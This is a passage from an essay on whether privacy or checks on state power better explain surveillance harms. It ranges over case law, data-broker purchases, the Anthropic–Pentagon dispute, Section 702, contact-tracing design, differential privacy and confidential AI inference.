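In *The Problems with Privacy's Problem* (1995), Seidman agrees that police violence deserves more attention but says that Stuntz has mostly misidentified the problem with privacy. According to Stuntz's *Reply* (1995), Seidman thought the law had already moved a long way towards regulating coercion. He also doubted that anyone could still define a private sphere, because a government that can regulate almost everything can make people give up their privacy in return for things it could otherwise refuse them. For instance, a city that may deny a trader a licence can demand inspections as a condition of granting one. Stuntz conceded that Seidman might be right, but answered that even a government with such wide powers is not free to club people in the street.

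Seidman's point also applies to companies, which is a reason to agree with Kagan that people did not freely choose Location History.

Yeager (1997), in *Does Privacy Really Have a Problem in the Law of Criminal Procedure?*, defends privacy more directly. He argues that courts supervise police use of force lightly because of the conditions in which officers use it, not because judges are obsessed with privacy. Describing every police wrong as coercion would therefore do little to reduce violence, and it would obscure people's right not to be spied on. Yeager also thinks courts can protect privacy without dismantling regulation, because groups have kinds of power that individuals lack, and this justifies investigating groups more intrusively. That argument explains inspections of companies better than income tax returns, which individuals also have to file.

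New technology has strengthened Yeager's case for a separate right against spying. Stuntz noticed that, apart from wiretaps and secret house searches, courts rarely found a "search" unless an officer had confronted someone, and he largely approved of this. But no officer confronted any of the 19 people in the geofence when the police obtained their data. A law concerned only with coercion would place few limits on such searches until the police confronted someone in person.

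Stuntz's approach still handles the mayor's case better than *Katz* does, because a court could ask whether the police had a good enough reason to clear the square. Stuntz's approach would not help the people who stayed home because they expected the police to come.

### Challenging secret surveillance

Chatrie learned about the search because prosecutors used the results against him. People whose messages an intelligence agency reads may never find out, and American courts make it hard for them to sue.

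In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They worked with people who were likely targets, and some had begun flying overseas to talk to them in person. The Supreme Court rejected their case by five votes to four because they could not show that interception of their own communications was "certainly impending".

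Alito's majority opinion listed five things that would all have to happen. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law to do it, get approval from a secret court, succeed in intercepting messages, and capture the plaintiffs' own conversations among them. Even if each step were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The Court also said people could not gain the right to sue by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared.

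This is understandable on the privacy-centred account, since the plaintiffs could not identify any exposure. On the power-centred account, it leaves out the injury they were complaining about. The government could listen to them if it chose, and they had already changed how they worked because of that.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against 46 countries, normally requires applicants to be victims of a violation. But in *Klass v. Germany* (1978), it let five lawyers challenge a wiretapping law without proving that anyone had tapped their phones, because otherwise a state could avoid review by keeping its surveillance secret. The judges recognised that the "menace of surveillance" itself interferes with people's freedom to communicate.

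*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) settled who may bring complaints about secret surveillance. Zakharov, an editor, objected to a system that gave Russia's security services direct access to mobile phone calls. The court considered whether the law could affect him, either because it targeted a group he belonged to or because it covered everyone who used the service, and whether Russia offered an effective remedy to people who suspected surveillance. If a country offers no such remedy, anyone the law could affect may complain. Otherwise, applicants must show that their situation puts them at risk of surveillance, but they still need not prove that anybody watched them.

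Zakharov won his case. Russian law required a judge's approval for interception, but officers did not have to show that approval to the phone company, and the equipment did not log interceptions. An officer who intercepted calls without approval would therefore have been very hard to catch.

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), journalists and campaign groups challenged the bulk interception that Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had revealed in 2013. British agencies had been copying and searching huge quantities of international communications. The court held that bulk interception can be lawful if safeguards apply from start to finish. It listed eight matters that national law must cover, including who authorises interception, how analysts select and examine messages, when they delete them, and who independently supervises the process.

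Britain's system failed the test. A government minister authorised the warrants instead of someone independent of the government, and warrant applications did not describe the types of search terms analysts would use. Analysts could also search for a named person without prior internal approval. Sweden lost a similar case on the same day because of different gaps in its safeguards.

### Non-domination or box-ticking?

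The Dutch legal scholar Bart van der Sloot read the earlier Strasbourg cases as a turn towards non-domination. In *A new approach to the right to privacy* (2018), he argued that the court had traditionally asked whether a state had interfered with a particular person and whether it had a good enough reason. In mass surveillance cases, however, the judges had begun to ask whether the law itself left officials with unchecked power.

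*Zakharov* supports his reading. The court objected that Russian officers could listen to Zakharov without anyone stopping them, so it did not need to find that they had done so. On this approach, an intelligence agency, like Pettit's kindly slave master, cannot defend itself by saying that it has behaved well so far.

Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. They argue that human rights law requires a court to ask whether a measure leaves the core of the right untouched, has a proper basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim, and has benefits that outweigh its harm. In their view, the court in *Big Brother Watch* examined only the legal basis and took the government's word on necessity and benefit. They endorse the legal scholar Daniella Lock's description of this approach as "covert box-ticking", and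 they think it shows governments how to make mass surveillance look lawful.

Duroy and Scheinin's strongest point is that the court called bulk interception "valuable" without testing whether it was. Because terrorists are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose software screens ten million people, including 100 who are planning attacks. If it detects 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 100,000 people, of whom only 90 are plotters. Duroy and Scheinin also examined six supposed successes that Britain's reviewer of terrorism laws, David Anderson, published in 2015. In at least four of them, investigators seem to have started with a suspect, so those cases do not show that bulk interception finds unknown threats.

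But Anderson, who carried out a fuller review in 2016 with access to secret material and about 60 case studies, concluded that bulk interception was of vital use to British intelligence. The false-alarm argument is also weaker when analysts start from a known phone number and look for its contacts. However, outsiders cannot check most of Anderson's examples, and a court that accepts secret evidence of benefits without testing it cannot weigh those benefits against the harm.

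"Box-ticking" also understates how demanding the test is, since both Britain and Sweden failed it. On a theory of non-domination, independent approval and supervision are much of what makes power acceptable, so a court that examines these safeguards is addressing the real question. But the safeguards must also work in practice, as the court said in a 2022 case against Bulgaria. Duroy and Scheinin doubt that it will apply this requirement equally to Western European governments.

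The rulings show that the judges distrust Russia and Hungary more than they distrust Britain and Sweden. That may be a sensible way to predict abuse, but it fits poorly with van der Sloot's theory. If unchecked power is wrong even when the government holding it means well, a government's good reputation is no reason to examine its powers less closely.

Duroy and Scheinin would also forbid suspicionless surveillance of intimate matters, such as health and desires, and of confidential relationships with family, doctors or lawyers, whatever procedural safeguards were in place. They find support in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), in which a Telegram user challenged rules requiring online services to store messages and help the security services decrypt them. The court held that general access to the content of messages "without sufficient safeguards" damaged the very essence of the right to private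 life.

That phrase could still allow Russia's rules, since a state might argue that its safeguards are sufficient. An absolute limit would be firmer, and it covers a harm that van der Sloot's approach can miss. If an analyst reads a patient's messages to a therapist, the patient is exposed even if an independent judge approved the search and an auditor checked it afterwards.

Duroy and Scheinin also criticise the EU's separate Court of Justice. In 2014 the court struck down a law requiring phone and internet companies to retain records of everyone's communications. In 2020 it accepted such retention when a country faces a serious and genuine threat to national security. The later judgment weakened the court's earlier position but still required time limits and independent review.

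#### Cameras that look for trouble

The Strasbourg court has decided only one case on facial recognition. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. Police apparently used facial recognition to identify him from pictures online and then to find him on the metro, where they arrested him. The court found that Russia had violated his rights, but it did not rule on whether police may use the technology in general.

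It has not yet ruled on software that looks for suspicious events instead of faces. A French law passed for the 2024 Olympics allowed police to test AI that analyses video for signs such as abandoned bags, crowd movements and dangerous crowding. The law forbids facial recognition and the processing of biometric data, which is information about people's bodies or behaviour that can identify them. Duroy and Scheinin argue that the software has to analyse bodies and pick individuals out of a crowd, so they think it uses biometric data anyway and may violate the core of privacy.

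That argument is plausible for software that follows one person's behaviour, but weaker for software that only measures how full a square is. An alert about crowding could save lives at a concert or help police break up a demonstration, without naming anyone. Van der Sloot's approach would let a court ask more useful questions, such as who receives the alert, what the police may do in response and who can hold them to account. If the judges decided that nobody's private life was involved, the court would have to ask these questions under Article 11 of the Convention, which protects peaceful assembly.

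## Government analysis of bought and pooled data

In *Chatrie*, the police used a warrant to make Google hand over its records. A government can also buy similar records, and the Supreme Court did not say whether it needs a warrant to do so. Officials call such records *commercially available information*, meaning data about people that anyone can buy from brokers. An agency may hold each record lawfully and still learn things from the collection that no single record shows.

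### Buying instead of demanding

Suppose a weather app asks for a phone's location and the user agrees. The app's maker sells the coordinates to a data broker, along with the advertising identifier that Apple or Google has assigned to the phone. Brokers also gather data from the automated auctions that fill advertising space in apps. The auctioneer often tells every bidder, including those who lose, which phone will show the advertisement and where it is. A government official who subscribes to the broker's database can draw a box round a building on a map, see which phones were inside, and then trace where each phone was overnight.

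These records rarely include names, but leaving names out protects people very little because their movements are so distinctive. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four times and locations were enough to single out 95% of them. Brokers sell purchase histories and browsing records in much the same way.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops phone companies and online services from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it does not stop most brokers from selling data to it. Agencies also argue that buying something on the open market is not a search. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data it had bought. The National Security Agency later acknowledged buying records of Americans'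 internet connections, which show what a device contacted but not what it sent.

The agencies rightly point out that a foreign spy or a stalker can buy the same data. A privacy-centred writer would take that as a reason to ban its sale to anyone. A power-centred writer would answer that a stalker, however dangerous, cannot put people on a no-fly list or deport them, so government purchases need a separate check.

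In January 2022 a panel of advisers reported on intelligence agencies' data purchases to Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence. Her office released the report in June 2023. The panel found that the agencies were buying a large amount of data but had no full account of what they bought or how they used it. The data covered nearly everyone, and much of it was as sensitive as information that agencies could once obtain, if at all, only by targeting a particular person for a reason. The panel warned that officials could use it to identify everyone who attended a protest.

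The panel also thought the data was valuable and did not propose giving it up. It recommended that agencies catalogue their purchases, write rules for them and take more care with sensitive information. Those steps would reduce exposure if agencies followed them, but each agency would still largely supervise itself. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without first completing the required privacy assessments, and that one employee had used the data to track co-workers.

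### The cost of reading everything

Until recently, agencies could buy far more data than their analysts could read. If an analyst needed an hour to work out who owned a phone and how that person lived, a million phones would keep 500 analysts busy for a year. Lermen and colleagues' AI agent cost $1 to $4 per forum user, and at that rate software could attempt the same work on a million phones for $1 million to $4 million. The tasks differ and the software would make mistakes, but the saving is large enough that an agency no longer has to choose whom to investigate first.

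AI also makes it easier to link records that were never designed to be linked. Older software could match two databases if both contained the same identifier, such as a phone number. A language model can also compare a receipt, a forum post and a location history, and infer that they probably belong to one person. An official can then ask it in ordinary English which people in a town have recently begun attending a mosque or seeing a divorce lawyer.

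The privacy-centred account explains much of what is wrong with government analysis of bought and pooled data, because Solove's category of aggregation covers learning new facts about a person by combining records. It explains less well why people should object before officials have searched the data for information about them. On the power-centred account, people can object as soon as officials are able to run such searches on anyone without a judge's permission.

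### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over this kind of analysis became public in early 2026. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told the company in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

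The company said Claude was not reliable enough for either purpose. It also argued that AI had changed what surveillance could achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave purchased data as an example in a public statement on 26 February. The Pentagon maintained that it needed Claude for every lawful purpose.

But software that analyses lawfully purchased records may not break any surveillance law, so a promise to obey the law does not rule out the use Anthropic feared. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. This is only Anthropic's account, but it suggests that purchased data was close to the centre of the disagreement.

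On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a *supply-chain risk*, a designation Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. He also mentioned a law that might let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to their military work.

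OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The company later said it had added a term against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired data. How much the term restricts depends on what counts as "deliberate", but the Pentagon seems to have accepted from OpenAI a limit close to one it had rejected from Anthropic.

#### Two courts

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also held that it had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond beforehand, and that the law Hegseth used in that case concerned adversaries who might sabotage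 a system.

The government's own records helped Anthropic. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, an official complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, the same official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a military operation.

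Lin did not decide whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal, or whether anyone's privacy was at stake. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The ruling therefore settled almost nothing on the privacy-centred account. It matters more on the power-centred account, because companies are less likely to refuse a government that can ruin them for explaining their refusal.

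The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

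A major question in the case was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. The majority decided that it does not, and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading could turn ordinary licence terms into security threats. That worry seems justified, since many suppliers openly limit how customers may use their products.

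On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March order, but its appeal was on hold until the Washington court ruled. Michigan Public, in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, expected the government to fight her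 August ruling as well.

#### Should a supplier set limits on a state?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president and legislators can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Hegseth accused them of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions. Writing for a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a milder version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work for it, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology.

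A Pentagon official said that Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. No commander would want to do that during an attack, or to guess how a company's lawyers would interpret "mass surveillance". At the appeal hearing, judges also worried that AI models are unpredictable "black boxes". Lin, however, noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in that respect than other companies' models.

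All of this gives the Pentagon good reasons to buy from another supplier, but it does much less to justify cutting Anthropic off from unrelated customers. Lin found that the restrictions on the Pentagon's version of Claude existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see officials' prompts nor shut the model down once they had installed it, and the company had offered to help them switch suppliers.

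Lazar's "who" standard concerns what gives someone the authority to exercise power over others. Anthropic would struggle to meet it if it directed military operations, but declining to help requires less authority than giving orders. For example, a printer who refuses to print a ministry's blacklist is not governing the ministry, as long as the ministry can hire another printer.

Hegseth told Anthropic that no other AI company had raised its concerns. Having competitors made Anthropic's refusal easier to defend but less effective, as OpenAI's quick agreement showed. If only one company could do the work, its refusal would restrain the state far more, but the company would hold the kind of unaccountable power that power-centred writers fear. They can therefore welcome a company's refusal without wanting a country to depend on it. Anthropic's managers could also change their minds, or new owners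 could replace them, and Americans would have no say.

Who imposes the limit matters less in the privacy-centred account. If Claude does not analyse people's records, it does not expose them, whatever Anthropic's motives. But the brokers and the agencies that bought the data still have it, and the agencies can analyse it with another model. Anthropic's restriction also protected only Americans, although a foreigner has just as much to lose when software reconstructs her private life. The privacy-centred account barely addresses autonomous weapons, the other use Anthropic refused.

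### Joining the government's own files

Governments also hold a great deal of data they did not buy. To find waste and fraud, Trump ordered federal agencies in March 2025 to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team he had set up in January, was already seeking access to several agencies' databases. Immigration officials wanted data that other agencies had collected for taxes and health care. The government also linked a citizenship-checking system to Social Security records so that states could check their voter rolls.

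Officials have good reasons to join some of these files. An agency that compares its payments with death records can stop paying people who have died. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. But comparing two lists for one purpose is very different from creating a pool of data that officials can search for any purpose.

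Congress had that danger in mind when it passed the Privacy Act of 1974. In the 1960s, officials had proposed a national data centre that would combine federal records on computers. During Watergate, the public learned that Richard Nixon's White House had tried to use tax records against its opponents. The Act generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records, even to another agency, without written consent. It also restricts the records agencies keep of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as joining a protest. A 1988 amendment required written agreements before agencies match certain records by computer, and gave people a chance to contest the results before losing benefits.

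The Act therefore protects people from exposure and keeps agencies from combining their powers too easily, but its exceptions are wide. Employees may see records they need for their work. An agency may also share data for any "routine use" it defines, as long as that use is compatible with its reason for collecting the data. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it gives no rights to many of the immigrants officials want to find. Most of its rules also apply only to records that an agency retrieves by name or another personal identifier. An AI system that searches millions of documents by topic might fall outside them, even if its answers name people.

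Even people who have a claim may recover little if their only complaint is that their information was exposed. In the early 2000s, officials compared the details of about 45,000 pilots with Social Security files and found that one pilot, Stanmore Cooper, had received disability benefits because of HIV, which he had hidden from aviation regulators. Cooper sued over the sharing of his records, but in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the Privacy Act let him recover money only for financial losses, not for distress.

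The courts have disagreed about the sharing that began in 2025.

| Records | Who wanted them | Rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | DOGE staff | A judge restricted access in April 2025; the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June |
| Treasury, Education Department and federal personnel | DOGE staff | A judge blocked access in March 2025; an appeals court set that order aside in August |
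| Tax | Immigration officials | One judge refused to block the sharing agreement in May 2025; another suspended the sharing in November |
| Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes | Immigration officials | A judge blocked their use of the data in August 2025, then allowed basic details such as addresses in December |

In the case about the Treasury and other departments, the appeals court doubted that people suffer a recognisable injury when officials gain access to a database containing their records but nobody can show that anyone read them. This reasoning resembles the Supreme Court's in *Clapper* and has the same weakness, because people in a pooled database will rarely know which files anyone has opened.

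The tax case concerned identifiable people. Immigration officials asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the tax agency supplied about 47,000. The judge who suspended the sharing relied mainly on a tax confidentiality law that is stricter than the Privacy Act. Nissenbaum's theory also explains the objection easily, since people gave their addresses to pay tax. A power-centred writer would add that having to justify each request to another agency limits what an agency can do, and that a shared database removes this limit.

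Estonia shows that a government can connect its databases and still keep some checks on their use. Its agencies exchange records through a common system that logs each exchange, and citizens can look up many of the times officials have viewed their data. The log cannot undo exposure, but people can use it as evidence when they complain. It would be less useful if an AI system read everyone's file to answer every question, because millions of people would then see the same entry.

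### Bills on purchases and Section 702

In April 2024 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to limit such purchases by its own authorities.

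Campaigners now want Congress to deal with government purchases of data when it renews Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search this collection for an American's messages without a warrant. In 2024 an amendment requiring warrants for most such searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

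Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because a court had approved another year of it in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that collection can probably continue until 17 March 2027. The government wants Congress to restore the law quickly, and says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under it. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office described the 2025 rise, which was about a third, as slight.

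Supporters of renewing Section 702 hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects that the incoming Democratic majority would reform the law. However, Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, names two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, among those pressing for an early renewal. On 12 November, Demand Progress announced a letter from 27 groups that oppose using the defence bill for this purpose and want a warrant requirement and an end to warrantless purchases from data brokers (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

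The two reforms work best together. If Congress required warrants for Section 702 searches but did not ban purchases, agencies could still buy some of the same information, and a ban on purchases alone would not change the FBI's searches. Even together, the reforms would not stop an agency from using AI to analyse the tax and benefit records the government already holds. Foreigners would gain little from either, because the proposed warrant rule covers only Americans' communications.

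## Privacy-protecting design: contact tracing and chatbot logs

Warrants and purchase bans restrict what officials may do with records that somebody already holds. Engineers can sometimes design a system so that nobody holds the records or nobody can read them. For someone worried about exposure, this is close to an ideal remedy, because it relies less on the operator's good behaviour. It also makes the privacy-centred and power-centred accounts easy to compare, since any objection that remains once the data is safe must be about something other than exposure.

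### Tracing contacts without a list

In spring 2020, health services wanted phones to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The obvious method was to have every phone send a central server a list of the phones it had been near. The server could then alert the right people, but whoever ran it would also know who spent time with whom.

A group of academics designed an alternative called DP-3T. According to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020), several of them had belonged to PEPP-PT, a European tracing project, and wanted a decentralised version. Apple and Google then built a very similar system into their operating systems, which run almost all smartphones.

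1. Each day, the phone generated a random secret key.
2. It used the key to calculate short codes, which it broadcast over Bluetooth. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* has the code change about every 15 minutes, so that nobody can follow a phone around by its signal.
3. Nearby phones stored the codes they received, and used the strength of the signal to estimate distance.
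4. Anyone who tested positive could choose to upload their keys for up to the past 14 days.
5. Other phones downloaded those keys, recalculated the codes and compared them with the ones they had stored. If a phone found a long enough contact, it warned its owner.

The codes look random to anyone without the key, and each person's phone does the comparison. The server therefore holds only a list of meaningless numbers from infected people. Nearly 300 researchers signed an open letter in April 2020 backing such designs, because they feared governments would find other uses for a central record.

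Techdirt's *The Case For Contact Tracing Apps* said the system worked "without leaking any sensitive personal data", which is slightly overstated. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) criticises DP-3T for protecting the people who receive warnings better than the infected people whose keys become public. Once a woman uploads her key for Tuesday, anyone who had Bluetooth receivers in several shops that day can link her codes and retrace her route between them. But that takes effort and exposes far fewer people than a central list could.

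### What two companies decided

Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, helped design DP-3T. In July 2020 he wrote in The Guardian that privacy was not the problem with the companies' version. He worried that Apple and Google could decide what national health services were able to build. They had this power because they controlled the phones, and they didn't need anyone's data to use it.

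Britain's health service had first built an app that sent contacts to a central server. Apple normally stops iPhone apps from using Bluetooth freely in the background, which saves battery and makes tracking harder. Apple lifted this limit only for apps that used the new system and followed its rules. In tests, the British app recognised about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones, and the government abandoned it that June. France asked Apple to relax the limit, Apple refused, and France released a centralised app. The French app sent 14 warnings in its first three weeks.

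The rules also banned tracing apps from collecting location data. In April 2021 the two companies blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked people who tested positive to upload a list of the pubs and restaurants where they had checked in. Ministers could argue that the list would help find outbreaks, but they could appeal only to the companies.

Health officials did lose useful information. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Contact Tracing in the Real World* (2020), a post on a security researchers' blog, pointed out that officials need to know where people are falling ill to site field hospitals and send out protective equipment. Bambauer and Ray (2020) complained that the system restricted what health authorities could do with information, and their full paper describes a "privacy-above-all design" that rarely told users anything. A reply in Lawfare accuses them of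 factual errors and notes that South Korea, their model of a better response, had overridden potential privacy protections.

Much of the silence they complained about had little to do with privacy. An app can detect a meeting only if both people are running it. If 28% of the population use it and people mix at random, it covers about 8% of meetings (0.28 × 0.28), and a central server would not change that. Even so, Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app for England and Wales, which about 28% of people used regularly, prevented roughly 284,000 infections in its first three months.

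The companies were not responsible for everything that went wrong in Britain. A Chatham House case study of the British app links the app's history to concentrated markets for phone software and app stores, but also to a decade of cuts to public health.

#### Would a central register have been worse?

Defenders of the companies can reply that governments wanted a more dangerous system than the one they got. In PEPP-PT's centralised design, health authorities generated the codes, and *SpreadMeNot* (2020) warns that anyone with the keys could "track all registered citizens". Singapore shows how a government might come to use such a system for policing. Its ministers had said they would use tracing data only for tracing, but in January 2021 they acknowledged that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations, as *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021) notes. Parliament then limited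 police access to investigations of serious crimes.

The reply is good, and power-centred writers have as much reason as anyone to accept it, because a government with a map of everyone's contacts can find the organisers of any movement. But the reply shows only that Apple and Google made a good decision. *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* also refers to an argument that their system did not technically prevent health authorities from tracing contacts centrally, and left a dormant capacity for mass surveillance in the phones' operating systems. If that is right, people's protection depended on rules that the companies could change, as well as on the cryptography.

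Health ministries had no alternative, since no third company could make a tracing app work properly on iPhones, whereas the Pentagon could replace Anthropic with another supplier. Veale wanted the law to distribute this power more widely, including to governments, if better human-rights protections came with it. For example, a legislature could have required the companies to open the Bluetooth function on terms it had debated, including a ban on central lists. Phones would have sent the same codes and exposed the same amount of information, but voters could have changed the terms.

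### What differential privacy leaves open

Contact tracing hid people's meetings from the server. Differential privacy, the method of adding random noise to survey results, does something similar for each person's answers, and its guarantee is exact. Let *D* be a set of records and *D′* the same set with one person's record added or removed. A procedure *M* that produces statistics satisfies the guarantee if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

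*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]*.

Including or leaving out one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e* to the power *ε* (epsilon). A smaller *ε* gives more protection. At *ε* = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so a result that had a 20% chance of appearing without the person's record has a chance of between about 18% and 22% with it. Anyone who reads the result can learn very little about whether that person took part or what they said.

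An employer with three warehouses of 500 workers each might want to know where a strike is coming. An outside firm could survey the workers and report only how many at each site intend to strike, adding enough noise to satisfy differential privacy at *ε* = 0.1. With the usual kind of noise for counts, each reported figure would be within 30 of the true one about 95% of the time.

| Site | Workers who intend to strike | Figure the employer sees |
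|---|---|---|
| North | 62 | 71 |
| Harbour | 310 | 298 |
| South | 55 | 49 |

The employer now knows that Harbour will strike. It can move orders to the other sites, hire temporary staff in advance or announce that it is thinking of closing Harbour, but it cannot tell which workers to blame. It can only estimate that any given worker at Harbour has about a three-in-five chance of striking, and its estimate would have been the same if she had thrown the survey away. All 500 workers have still lost most of the advantage of surprise, even though none of them has been exposed.

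Differential privacy is designed to hide individuals while letting others learn about groups, which is why both a medical researcher and the employer want it. It limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result to a factor of *e* to the power *ε*. For a group of *k* people, the limit grows to *e* to the power *kε*. For 100 workers at *ε* = 0.1, that is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, which hardly limits anything.

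A defender of the privacy-centred account could say that the employer had no right to ask. That defence is fair if the workers believed the survey was about shift patterns, or if someone collects their true answers before adding the noise. It is harder to make if each worker's own phone adds the noise. Suppose the phone reports the true answer three times out of four and the opposite answer otherwise. Any single report is then weak evidence, because a striker is only three times as likely as anyone else to be reported as a "yes". But at Harbour the employer should expect about 280 reports of "yes" (three-quarters of 310, plus a quarter of 190). Since it knows how often phones give the wrong answer, it can estimate the number of strikers, usually to within 40.

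A law against punishing a site for planning a lawful strike would help the workers, as would a rule that the union must approve such surveys and see the results. Adding more noise to the figures would help only if it made them useless to everyone.

### AI that its operator cannot read

AI companies now offer similar protection for whole conversations. A small model can run entirely on a phone or laptop, so nothing the user types has to leave the device. Larger models need a data centre, where *confidential computing* is meant to provide the same protection. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes the main tool, a sealed area in the processor that encrypts its memory. The hardware also provides *remote attestation*, a cryptographic proof of which software is running, which a user's device can check before sending anything.

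This technology is in commercial use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model this way and publishes the approved versions of its model, software and instructions. Anthropic has published its own approach. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) says the practical question for companies deploying such services is how much speed they lose.

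The protection has gaps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that users still have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines against physical attack. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) argues that existing systems can leak the model's answers as well as the model itself, and proposes splitting the work so the cloud never sees the sensitive part.

Even a perfect privacy design would leave the company in control of the model. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models and would continue to run on Apple's devices and its private cloud. If the design works, Google won't see what iPhone users ask. But Google will still have shaped the answers that hundreds of millions of people get, and Apple will still choose when to update the model and what it refuses to discuss.

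A device can also restrict what its owner does without revealing its contents to anyone. In 2021 Apple planned to have iPhones compare photos bound for its cloud storage with a list of known images of child abuse. The company would have learned nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that governments could demand additions to the list, such as pictures popular with dissidents, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. The privacy protection was strong for anyone with ordinary photos, so the dispute was largely about who would control the list.

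Attestation can also check power. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* adapts it to public funding, where an applicant might want proof that a funder used the approved model and instructions on every proposal. The applicant could then catch a funder that secretly switched models. Attestation would not show that the approved model was fair, which would require examining its decisions.

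### Why companies keep conversations

ChatGPT shows people their old conversations, so OpenAI has to store them. Providers also scan stored chats for abuse, use them to find faults and, unless the user opts out, often train new models on them. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to hurt someone, human reviewers read the conversation and may alert the police. A provider that could not read chats would be unable to do this.

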